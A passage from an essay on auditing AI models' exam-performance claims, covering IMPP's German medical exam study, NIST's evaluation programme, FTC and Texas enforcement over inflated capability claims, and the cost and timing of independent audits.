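| Government institute | Whatever developers agree to | Good | Good, with a secure test site | Slow so far |

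The German medical exams are the best example of what an examining body can contribute. IMPP, which holds the rights to them, gave Cirkel and colleagues the questions, official answers and students' results, which no outsider could have assembled. Cirkel and colleagues finished testing within two months, in February and March 2026, and included a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March. The paper came out at the end of August, so most of the delay came after the testing.

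The arrangement has weaknesses too. IMPP is among the authors' affiliations, so the examining body helped to write the study of its own exam. Copyright and exam security prevent the researchers from releasing the questions, even in anonymised form, so outsiders can't recheck individual answers. To test the commercial models, Cirkel and colleagues had to send the questions to the developers' servers. A developer can promise not to keep or train on them, but the examiners have to trust that promise. The researchers avoided this problem with the open models by running them on their own machines.

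Casetext got GPT-4 before release, so unlike a university without that access, it could have a result ready for launch day. But Casetext profited from a high score, its team had no official graders, and no examining body supplied the distribution of scores. The errors in the headline result came from the parts of the test that an examining body could have handled.

A single case suggests that examining bodies can report results that are awkward for them. These bodies aren't neutral about their exams, and might prefer to hear that machines find their questions hard or that a pass still means something. But when NBME employees tested ChatGPT on the medical sample questions, they reported higher scores than the outside researchers had under strict marking.

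A government body could hold the questions and run the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply private datasets and developers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. If a developer hands over the model itself, the questions never have to leave that environment. A bar examiner could supply retired questions, and NIST could test models on them without the developers seeing them. But participation is voluntary, and NIST started with three tests and results from one model. The early work concentrates on models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will be a while before the programme can check a claim on the day a model launches.

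For now, the best arrangement is to divide the work. The examining body would supply the questions, the graders and the score distribution, and a university or government institute would run the test and publish the result. The developer would provide the model a few weeks early and search its training data, since no one else can. It could also pay the costs if it has no say in whether the result is published.

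### What happens when a claim is wrong?

A developer that learns of an error should add a dated correction to the page where the claim first appeared, leave the old figure visible, and notify any journal or partner that repeated it. This would take an afternoon. OpenAI did none of this for the bar percentile, although it was still issuing new versions of its technical report a year later. Researchers were still repeating the figure in 2026.

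Regulators can act when a company uses a capability claim to sell something. In the United States, advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission applied that rule to DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In a September 2024 complaint, the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability and agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The final order, from early 2025, forbids the company to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it does.

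The warning to subscribers is close to a duty to correct, and it reached the people who had relied on the claim. But the FTC had a simple case, because it alleged that DoNotPay had done no relevant testing. The FTC would have had a harder case against Casetext for advertising the 90th percentile, because Casetext had run a real test and the number was based on a real chart.

In the same month, Texas reached an agreement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. To support a rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain what any such figure means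 and how it was calculated. The same disclosure rule would have required OpenAI to say that it had used the February chart.

Newer laws mostly cover other kinds of statement. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would not normally include an inflated exam rank. California's AB 489, in effect since the same month, bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. It would apply to a chatbot that calls itself a doctor, but probably not to one that truthfully advertises a pass on a doctors' exam. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires valid and reproducible model evaluations, as the International Network notes, but that requirement is in its safety and security chapter. General consumer law therefore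 remains the main remedy for a false exam claim, and it works best against companies that sell to the public.

### Do audits cost too much time for too little?

An audit need not delay a model's release, though developers will object that it does, especially when competitors launch new models every few weeks. A developer can release the model with its raw multiple-choice score and add the essay marks and the rank when the graders have finished. The auditor can also do most of the preparation before the model exists, by choosing the exam, training the graders, collecting human papers and fixing the reference group. After that, the multiple-choice test takes a day or two and the essays perhaps two weeks. If OpenAI had done this in March 2023, it could still have announced on launch day that GPT-4 had probably passed.

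Small research teams have a better objection, because $9,000 for graders may be more than their whole budget. The International Network admits it doesn't know which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For exam claims, publishing the prompts and naming the reference group fairly clearly come first, because they cost almost nothing and would have exposed the largest error in the bar result. A team that can't pay for graders can still report the multiple-choice score and leave out the essays.

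Others will say that exam claims no longer matter much because the best models pass nearly everything, so auditors should spend their time elsewhere. On one set of recent German medical questions, Cirkel and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 66% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 98% with GPT-5.4. On this view, a $9,000 audit is unnecessary to decide whether a model that scores 98% has passed a multiple-choice exam.

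The claims that are replacing exam scores can have the same weaknesses. When a developer announces that its model matches professionals on most of their tasks, readers still need to know which professionals it was compared with, who judged the work and whether the developer ran the test itself. These questions are harder to answer than they were for the bar exam, which had an official answer key for half its points and a published pass mark.

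Even when a system scores 98%, an auditor should check whether it fails on the same tasks each time. Researchers at Princeton University point out that one system may do so while another with the same average score fails on different tasks from run to run. A hospital could send tasks in the first system's known weak areas to a doctor, but it would have to check all of the second system's work.
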